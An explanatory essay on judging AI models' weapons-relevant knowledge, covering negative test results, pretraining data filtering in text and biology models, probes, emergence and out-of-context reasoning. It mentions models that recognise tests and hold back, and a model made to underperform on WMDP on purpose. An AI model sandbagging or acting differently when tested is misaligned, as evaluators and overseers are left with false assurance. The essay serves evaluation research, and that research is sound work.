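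Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, raised no false alarms on roughly 81 harmless prompts. If the prompts had been randomly sampled from real conversations, this result would put the false-alarm rate below about 4%. But Anthropic invented the prompts, so this limit doesn't apply to real conversations.

Generated prompts also tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 100 prompts consist of ten groups of ten and the correlation is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 53 independent prompts. The upper limit then rises from 3% to roughly 5.7%, and even that holds only if the groups themselves are a random sample.

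An expert who knows where to look may find in an afternoon what thousands of random prompts would miss, so none of this makes hand-picked prompts worse than random ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a red-teaming campaign gets a hit from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One negative result from it is as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark where dangerous models give a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones half as often. But the strength of that evidence depends on the campaign's two percentages, which the testers can't learn by counting their prompts.

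### What one result covers

A negative result applies to one model on one date, with the tools and elicitation the testers used. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, asks testers to record the model version, the settings, whether safeguards were on and which company was running the model. The company matters because two companies can run the same model with materially different capabilities, so a tester might get a negative result from a copy that performs worse than the one the public uses.

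The elicitation also has to suit the model. The Network warns that a prompt which works badly on a given model "tells you little" about what the model could do with a better one. So testers who have confirmed their prompts on a positive control can't assume they will work equally well on the model they want to judge.

Some models can also now tell testing from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review. Suppose a test catches 90% of able models that try their best but only 30% of able models that hold back. If the test finds nothing, a tester who assumes full effort and started from a 20% chance that the model is able would report a remaining risk of 2.4%. If the model would hold back, the remaining risk is 14.9%. The Network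 adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its answers won't always reveal the problem.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users.

The date of a negative result matters even if the model doesn't change, because testers learn better ways to draw out what it knows. If the NNSA found nothing in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, that result covers only that model, tested with the prompts and tools the agency's staff had then. Anthropic's later models need their own tests.

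## Does leaving material out of training keep the knowledge out?

An evaluator who puts the chance that a model contains some secret at 1% is assuming that models rarely contain knowledge left out of their training data. Researchers have checked this by training two models in the same way, except that they removed a topic from one model's data, and then testing both. They have done this with language models and with biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The language models mostly lacked the removed facts. The biology models got worse at the removed topics but kept some ability, which the usual way of testing one of them failed to detect.

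### Removing a topic from a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a series of language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads). Each model has 6.9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. The team trained one model on all the data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

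The first filter rejected any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist terms. Another language model had picked these terms out of about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject. The filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. It was deliberately crude. On a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of those the team wanted to remove, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

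The second filter was a small language model that checked the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. The team used it in the last stage of training, which covered 50 billion tokens and included more scientific text. It cut the share of rejected documents in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The "strong" version relied on the word list throughout, while the "weak" version added the second filter in the last stage. The most elaborate combination the team tried increased the computing required by less than 1%.

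### A test that rewarded guessing

The team tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the question set on which OpenAI had Astra underperform on purpose. These questions, called WMDP-Bio, test proxy knowledge, which is related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. Each of the 1,273 questions has four possible answers, so random guessing should score about 25%.

However, always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. The team also showed three larger models the four answers without the question, and each model got at least half right. A filtered model could therefore score far above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any of the biology.

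O'Brien and colleagues rebuilt the test. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a harder version, called a cloze test, which never shows the model the answers side by side. The testers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. This works for 1,076 of the original 1,273 questions. The rest, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer, make sense only when all the options are shown.

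| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions removed | Answers shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 34% | 27% |

On the original questions, the filtered models seem to have kept a good deal of knowledge. But in the hardest format they scored 24% and 27%, and a model could easily get either score by guessing on a test of about a thousand questions. The unfiltered model, the positive control, did better, so the questions detect at least some of the knowledge.

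The filtered models scored 34–35% in multiple choice, too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck. They still scored below the unfiltered model, possibly because the filter had removed practice material for this kind of test. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

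O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the filtered models beat chance because they had learned general tricks for spotting the right answer. One of the team's failed experiments supports this. The team added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable, but the models often did better on the real questions afterwards. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the models had presumably become better at recognising what a biology answer looks like.

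Filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities. Across four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%.

The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge, because the team stopped training it once it got half of the original questions right. In the hardest format, it beat guessing by 11 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering can remove a modest amount of knowledge from a small model, but weaker evidence about models that are trained on far more text and reason much better.

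### Putting the knowledge back

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about the removed topics. The filtering withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Even Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats was enough to undo the suppression, but training on it did not change the filtered models' scores. This is what one would expect if suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights and filtering keeps it out.

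O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps of training can usually run several thousand. The researchers think finding good documents would be harder. The WMDP questions and papers are fairly harmless, yet they cost more than $200,000 to put together. Documents with real weapons information would presumably be harder to get.

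Filtering offered no protection when the prompt contained the information. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the summary. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the summary.

This matters a lot for a model with web search, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it without the model's help. Suppressing the topic after training made the models worse at using the passage, so the team recommends combining suppression with leaving the material out of training, but no combination withstood every attack they tried.

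Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be toxic without any precise information, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the documents. If that is right, filtering should work best on facts that appear in few documents and can't be worked out from other facts.

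### What slips through the filter

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents can miss a sentence about a forbidden topic in an article about something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but a few of them quoted a line or two of French, and the model learned some basic French from these quotations. Anyone who claims that a model developed an ability without relevant training data first needs to rule out the possibility that some of that data got through the filter.

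Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve biology. With token filtering, their largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was far less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

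The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered models in biology and about as well in other subjects. They could still identify medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline health questions, the best token-filtered model did so about twice as often as the unfiltered one. A model can apparently learn to refuse questions about a subject without much knowledge of it.

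Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are larger still. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. Even a small increase in mislabelled tokens made filtering much less effective.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, looked for a method that would tolerate such mistakes. They kept the unwanted documents in the training data but reserved a small part of the model's weights for them. Documents labelled as belonging to the topic could change only those weights, which the team set to zero after training. Unlabelled documents could change any of the weights. In a smaller trial with children's stories in two languages, unlabelled stories in the unwanted language still mostly changed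 the reserved weights, so setting those weights to zero removed much of what the stories had taught.

The team used this method, called knowledge localisation, to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, though training on general knowledge became about 6% less efficient. Bringing the biology back took 92 million tokens of further training after localisation, 85 or 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was, and 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Removal by localisation is therefore about as durable as removal by filtering, and the main advantage of localisation is that mislabelled documents affect it less.

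A still newer method also uses the rejected documents during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then at regular intervals during pretraining adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of them. Undoing this took 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone in their largest model, which has about a billion weights, and three times as much in their smallest.

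However, the amounts of text were tiny. The largest model matched an unfiltered one after 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. Every method that Glarou and Jaggi tried eventually failed.

Filtering held up for about 300 million tokens in one experiment and failed after 0.10 million in another. The models and filters were different, but the gap is probably also partly due to what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with specific answers. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text in general, and a model may quickly get better at that by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, without learning many facts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shilov and colleagues also measured text prediction and needed at least 85 million tokens. Even so, any estimate of how durable filtering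 is has to specify which ability it refers to.

### Biology models and their developers' tests

Biology models learn in much the same way as language models. A DNA model learns to predict the next letter of a genome, and many protein models learn to fill in missing parts of a protein. Scientists can use them to predict whether a mutation will stop a protein from working, or to design new sequences. Developers usually publish the weights, so anyone can train these models further, and filtering the training data has become the most common safeguard.

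Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, other animals and plants. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes their reason, which was to keep the model from spreading the ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The developers of the protein model ESM3-open removed sequences unique to viruses and any sequence on an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

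Both teams tested their models and reported that the exclusions had worked. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses less well than those of viruses that infect bacteria, which had stayed in the training data. It was also poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

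These tests showed that the models made poor predictions about viruses when used in the ordinary way. They didn't show whether the models had learned anything about viruses that doesn't appear in their normal output. Maiwald and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is unclear how much of its weakness came from the filter.

### Signals inside Evo 2

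Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2 with their BioRiskEval evaluations. They first repeated the usual test, comparing the model's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. The average correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Others had taken low scores like this as evidence that the model knew little about the subject.

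The team then looked at Evo 2's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that represent what it has picked up so far as it processes a sequence. Without changing the model, they fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that uses these numbers to predict the laboratory measurements. The probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.16, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. In a separate test on how severe the disease from different strains of one virus would be, the best probe reached 0.46.

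Evo 2 scored near zero partly because the test failed to elicit knowledge that was in the model. A tester who relied on the model's normal output would have concluded that it contained almost no relevant knowledge, but a second method found several times as much.

A correlation of 0.16 is still weak. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the work for general readers by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable to weaponise easily today. Matching ESM-2 is also a small achievement, since Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models.

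The probe also contributed some of the knowledge, because the researchers fitted it to measurements of the same viruses. To see how much a probe could do without a DNA model, Wei and colleagues fitted others to Llama 3.1, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher than Llama on mutations and 77% higher on disease severity, so Llama scored about 0.10 and 0.26. More than half of each of Evo 2's scores may therefore not come from what it learned from DNA. The remainder is reasonable evidence that Evo 2 learned something about the excluded viruses from the permitted genomes.

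This is about as close as these experiments come to the kind of spontaneous capability Khlaaf doubts, and even here the signal was useless until someone fitted a probe to it.

### How far related data can restore the ability

Training a biology model on data related to what its developers removed can bring back part of the ability. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 on close relatives of a virus, it soon became good at predicting that virus's genome without having seen it. Training on more distant relatives helped much less, improving predictions by about a fifth in one case and making no significant difference in the other.

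Black and colleagues gave Evo 2 extra training on a range of human viruses, then tested whether it could pick out mutations with a certain property in a virus that was not among them. Before the extra training, Evo 2 did no better than chance (a score of 0.5). Afterwards it scored 0.59, while a tool built for the task scored 0.8. The training also improved its predictions of other unseen viral genomes, but only slightly, and not significantly more than training on viruses that infect bacteria did.

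Because the exclusion only partly worked, Black and colleagues want tests designed to rule out harmful abilities in such models, and stress that these tests must be highly sensitive. They think it is unclear whether the usual measures are suitable. Someone trying to cause harm can tolerate many failures, so a model that predicts viral genomes poorly on average could still be dangerous if it occasionally produced something that worked.

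In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported the best controlled of the biology experiments. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. Each filtered model therefore has an unfiltered counterpart of the same size, which Evo 2 lacks. Filtering made the larger models worse at all three tasks the team tested on viral proteins, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

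But the filtered models also got better at viral proteins as they grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's predictions about viral mutations improved by 0.196 in correlation. A model trained without proteins labelled as viral improved by 0.071, about 36% as much (margin of error 13% to 60%). This filter left in non-viral proteins closely related to the viral ones, which may explain some of the improvement.

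The team also tried to improve the largest filtered model using only data that the filter would have allowed. Training it on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

Maiwald and colleagues restored the ability almost completely for less than $80 in computing, but they needed data from the viral families they had removed. They estimate that undoing the text filter in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable documents. The main obstacle in both cases is getting the data, which is hardly an obstacle for viral proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

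### Isolated facts and shared patterns

The most likely reason for the difference between text and biology models is how much the removed material had in common with the rest of the data. The result of a particular experiment might appear in only a few documents. If a filter removes them, a model usually can't work out the result from anything else on the internet.

Viral proteins are made of the same building blocks as other proteins and follow the same chemistry. A change that makes a human or bacterial protein unstable will often do the same to a viral one, so a model can learn something about viruses without seeing any. Consistent with this, Maiwald and colleagues found that in their larger models, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a viral protein stays stable, which depends largely on general chemistry, than to predictions of how well it functions for the virus.

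But shared patterns explain only part of what a model can do. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some viral families from the training data and kept others, their models got worse mainly at the removed families. They concluded that the models relied on data from each family and did not readily generalise from the others. Wei and colleagues found much the same with Evo 2, where data from close relatives of a virus helped a lot and data from distant ones helped very little. A biology model trained without a group of viruses therefore seems to have a little knowledge that applies to the whole group, but not much about any particular virus in it.

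The experiments also measured different things. The chance-level scores in text came from questions about facts, while most of the biology tests measured how well a model continues or ranks sequences. When Glarou and Jaggi measured something similar in text, filtering failed almost immediately. The difference between recalling a fact and recognising a pattern may matter more than whether the model learned from text or biological data.

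### What this implies for secret nuclear data

Nobody has published an experiment like these on nuclear weapons knowledge, so the results apply only by analogy. How well they apply depends on what kind of secret is missing from the training data.

Some secrets may be isolated facts, such as a measurement from a weapons test. The closest comparison is with the text models of O'Brien and colleagues. A model that was never trained on the measurement should do no better than chance, even if it is strong in physics. Khlaaf would then be right that a negative result reflects the missing data, and an evaluator would have good reason to start with a low probability that the model can give the answer. The main doubt is whether this holds for today's leading models, which are far larger than any in these experiments and may be better at piecing a fact together from scattered hints.

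Secrecy should keep such facts out more reliably than filtering does, as long as they stay secret, because a web search can't supply them. Someone could paste a classified report into the conversation, but that person would already have the secret. Further training restored the biology models' abilities inexpensively, but it requires the missing data, and almost nobody has classified weapons data to train on.

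It is hard for a developer to be sure that a model never saw a secret. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* targeted a known subject and still missed about 2% of the relevant documents in testing. An AI company can't easily build a filter for classified information, because its staff aren't allowed to know what to look for. If an old report on the public internet reveals a secret in one sentence, the company may train on it without noticing, as GPT-2's developers did with French text. The model would then seem to have worked out the secret by itself.

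Other secrets may be values or relationships that public physics partly determines. For these, the biology models are a better guide. A model might predict them roughly, but better than chance, without having seen any secret data, and larger models might predict them more accurately. Khlaaf claims that science does not support the idea that capabilities emerge without further training. That claim is too strong for this kind of knowledge, although the best counterexample so far is a weak signal inside a DNA model.

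A negative result would also be less reassuring for secrets of this second kind. Evo 2 appeared to have almost no knowledge of mutations in human viruses until researchers looked beyond its normal output. Red-teamers who only ask Claude questions could miss partial knowledge of weapons physics in the same way. Fitting a probe to look for that knowledge would require the correct values, and if those were classified, only people with the right clearance could fit it.

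## Can a model work out what it was never taught?

Khlaaf told Gault that the idea of nuclear capabilities emerging without further training is "not aligned with the available science". This claim is hard to judge without defining "emerging". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that AI researchers use the term both for sudden jumps in a test score as models grow and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have.

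A model could gain an ability nobody trained it to have in two ways. It might infer a fact during training from hints scattered across many documents, none of which states it, or it might reason its way to a new result while answering a question. Most of the published argument about emergence concerns jumps in scores, which are less relevant to nuclear secrets than either of these.

### Scores that jump with scale

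*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Small models do no better than guessing on such a task, and past a certain size the score climbs steeply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), quotes figures for three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

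Wei, Tay and colleagues give an example of a negative result that was correct for the model tested but a poor guide to a later one. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different design as a remedy. Google later beat chance with a model about three times as large and of much the same design.

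Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps result from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, so that the whole answer is right with probability p^5. If p rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as the models grow, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. All-or-nothing marking makes the last of these even steps look like a breakthrough.

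The team tested this on GPT-3 and its relatives. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves, although the models' outputs were the same. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for choosing the right option. The team also chose measures that made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

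This matters for weapons tests because many of them also mark answers right or wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark reports how often some hidden score exceeds a cut-off, so the reported figure can jump while the hidden score rises gradually. A model that gets four out of five steps right may therefore get the same failing result as a model that knows nothing.

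Some jumps remain under gentler measures, however. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used two large sets of exam-style questions to test models at different points in training. They found the same sudden improvement when they measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which allows for partial credit. The improvement began once the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Berti and colleagues also object that counting wrong digits is an odd way to judge arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000.

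More recent work suggests why both sides could find support. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only their random starting points. Near the critical size, some models succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size would have seen a jump.

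*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, though at different points in training. A model gained the skill when it learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into a version of the model saved shortly before it gained the skill, the earlier version gained most of the skill too.

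If large models behave like these small ones, two models trained on the same text could differ in whether they have an ability at all. That would be one more reason not to assume that a negative result for one model also holds for its successor. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps in ability are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### What the curves leave open

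None of this shows whether a model can know something missing from its training data. Both sides measured how scores change with size, but neither removed anything from the data to see whether the ability would still appear. The internet is full of worked sums, so GPT-3 had many chances to learn addition, whether it did so suddenly or gradually. An ability that nobody taught could also grow smoothly, as the filtered protein models' predictions about viruses did.

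Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that their tasks were "not explicitly included in pre-training". They meant that nobody had set out to train the models on those tasks, which is a much weaker claim than that the training text contained nothing relevant. So the debate over sudden jumps in ability gives little support to either Khlaaf, who might cite the sceptics, or Anthropic, which might cite the believers.

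Lu and colleagues (2023) suspected that larger models had become better at picking up a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) rather than gaining separate new abilities. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than guessing on 20 of them. Of the other two tasks, one relied on memory and the other on grammar.

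If Lu and colleagues are right, much of what looked like new reasoning came from the prompt. That would support Khlaaf's scepticism about abilities that appear by themselves, but it is less reassuring for security, because anyone can put examples in a prompt. Berti and colleagues doubt how far the finding applies to later models. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, well beyond anything in Lu's experiments.

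A different result in the survey may explain how a later Claude could have knowledge that an earlier one lacked, without anything spontaneous happening. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share they started to learn the facts, and there was a similar jump as the models got larger. A bigger model could therefore recall a rare government report that its predecessor was also trained on but couldn't recall.

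### A city known only by its distances

The claim that models can combine scattered hints has better experimental support. A developer may delete every document that states a dangerous fact but leave many that each hint at part of it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints during training, an ability called out-of-context reasoning. The tests used harmless facts, such as the identity of a city.

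The team gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as City 50337. They then fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the distances and directions from these coded cities to cities identified by name, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised. Each copy was trained on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per coded city, and no example stated what a code name stood for.

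The researchers then asked the models directly which city was which, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning before the answer. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked what people eat in a coded city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, the models gave the correct food a probability of 57%, though none of the examples had mentioned food.

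A model might often answer "Paris" for reasons unrelated to the distances. To account for this, the researchers measured a baseline, which was how often the models gave the same answer when the question contained a different code name. A model that always named one of the five cities but ignored the code name would average 20%. The fine-tuned models consistently beat their baselines.

Other tasks in the study required the models to combine evidence from many examples. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers showed the models individual flips, then asked about the coin's bias. The answers leaned in the correct direction for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. In another task, GPT-3.5 learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs and could write down most of their definitions,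 even one as arbitrary as x + 883.

The models were much less reliable when the hidden structure was more complicated. They struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the team mixed two functions without naming either, the models often failed to identify them, although they did better than the baseline. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave to both, so the ability may grow with scale, but the two models may differ in more than size.

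Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. Their data also made the task easier because it contained only examples about the hidden cities, with thousands for each one. Hints about a real secret would be buried among billions of unrelated documents. But a real training set is also more varied, which the researchers think could help.

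### Did the model already know the answer?

GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris before researchers gave the city a code name. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined what this kind of fine-tuning changes inside a newer model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. In many cases, the fine-tuning mostly added one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. The team also trained such a set of numbers directly, and adding it wherever a code name appeared produced the same behaviour.

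They suggest that the model already has an internal representation of the city, and that training only steers it towards that representation when the code name appears. They offer this as a loose hypothesis. Gemma barely managed the city and function tasks when they fine-tuned all its layers at once, but did better when they fine-tuned a single layer.

If the hypothesis is right, the experiment with the cities is weaker evidence than it first appears. The model identified a familiar city under a new name, which it couldn't have done if its training data had never mentioned Paris. Recognising something familiar is easier than reconstructing something absent from the training data.

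Even if the model could not have named a city, it might still have placed it on the map. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 predicted new distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres, which suggests that they had a rough idea of where each coded city was. Some secrets are more like a position than a name, such as the unknown value of a quantity that every physicist has a word for. The tests with functions and coins are perhaps a better comparison for that kind of secret than the test with cities.

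*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested another kind of inference, from an observation back to its most likely explanation. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no sample conversations. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt and asked the model to name that chatbot.

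GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after seeing German replies, but it also did so 49% of the time without seeing any replies. It didn't identify either of the other chatbots, and GPT-4o mini didn't identify any. A second experiment provided some further evidence. GPT-4o learned to use vowel words faster if it had first read the description of Axolotl, getting as far in four rounds of training as a model that hadn't read it did in seven.

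One success in three on a toy problem doesn't suggest that such models could assemble a weapon design from hints. Imran and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models do badly when they must chain several facts from their training without writing down the steps. Working out a real technical secret would probably require chaining many facts.

Other recent results concern behaviour more than facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists several. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could report that its code was insecure, and one fine-tuned on nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The models generalised much further than their narrow fine-tuning data would suggest, but again towards something their earlier training had covered.

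This evidence contradicts the claim that a language model can only repeat what its training documents state, but it is far from showing that a model has inferred a nuclear secret. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops listed new inferences from scattered public data among their possible concerns, but they meant inferences about weak points in nuclear facilities, not weapon design. The Forum describes the idea as theoretical and says it needs more research.

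### Deriving what someone removed

A model that can't infer a fact during training may still be able to derive it later from what it knows. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limits what any removal of knowledge can achieve. The paper distinguishes basic pieces of knowledge, called axioms, from concepts built out of them, called theorems.

Suppose a model learns to define a cat as an animal with ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger as a big, striped cat. A developer who wants to keep the model from reasoning about tigers might remove every mention of them from the training data. The model would still know about cats, size and stripes, so a user could describe a tiger in the prompt and the model could reason about it as before. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about zebras.

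The argument also applies to a model that never saw a tiger, since removing knowledge from a model can't work better than never training on it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer. That is another reason not to call Anthropic's classifier moot, though the paper doesn't test the argument with experiments.

The example works because the remaining knowledge is enough to define a tiger, and because the user already knows the definition. Someone looking for a nuclear secret doesn't have the definition. They may know what they want a device to do, but not how to make it do that, which is the secret. The model would have to search for an answer, and many may look plausible.

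Whether a model can work out a missing fact also depends on whether that fact follows from the others. A theorem in geometry can be derived from its axioms without any new observations, but an isolated fact, such as the result of a particular experiment, usually can't be derived from other facts. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to foresee what someone could infer from a given set of harmless facts, so a developer can't easily tell which secrets can be derived.

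### New results in mathematics

It was much less clear in October 2025 than it is now whether models can make long derivations. Khlaaf also said in Gault's article that language models fail at "the most basic mathematics". Older models did struggle with basic arithmetic, as their scores on three-digit addition show, but by the autumn of 2026 this was no longer a fair description of the best models.

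On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

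A month earlier, an internal Claude model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it separately. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. Computer scientists had proved many results by assuming the hypothesis was true, so if anything, the literature Claude learned from suggested that no such algorithm existed. It is hard to think of a clearer case of a model producing something that no document had taught it.

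Anthropic has described in more detail how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound, an earlier and partial result connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who was not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. None of its 650 ideas worked. Sumner, whose messages were mostly encouragement, asked it to try again. The model then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of small programs and reviewed one another's work.

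A tester who had stopped after the first session would have recorded a negative result. This seems to me the most important detail for anyone who tests models for weapons knowledge. Asking a model questions and reading its answers is a reasonable way to find out what it has stored, but a poor way to find out what it could derive if it had days to work, a computer to run programs on, and many copies checking each other.

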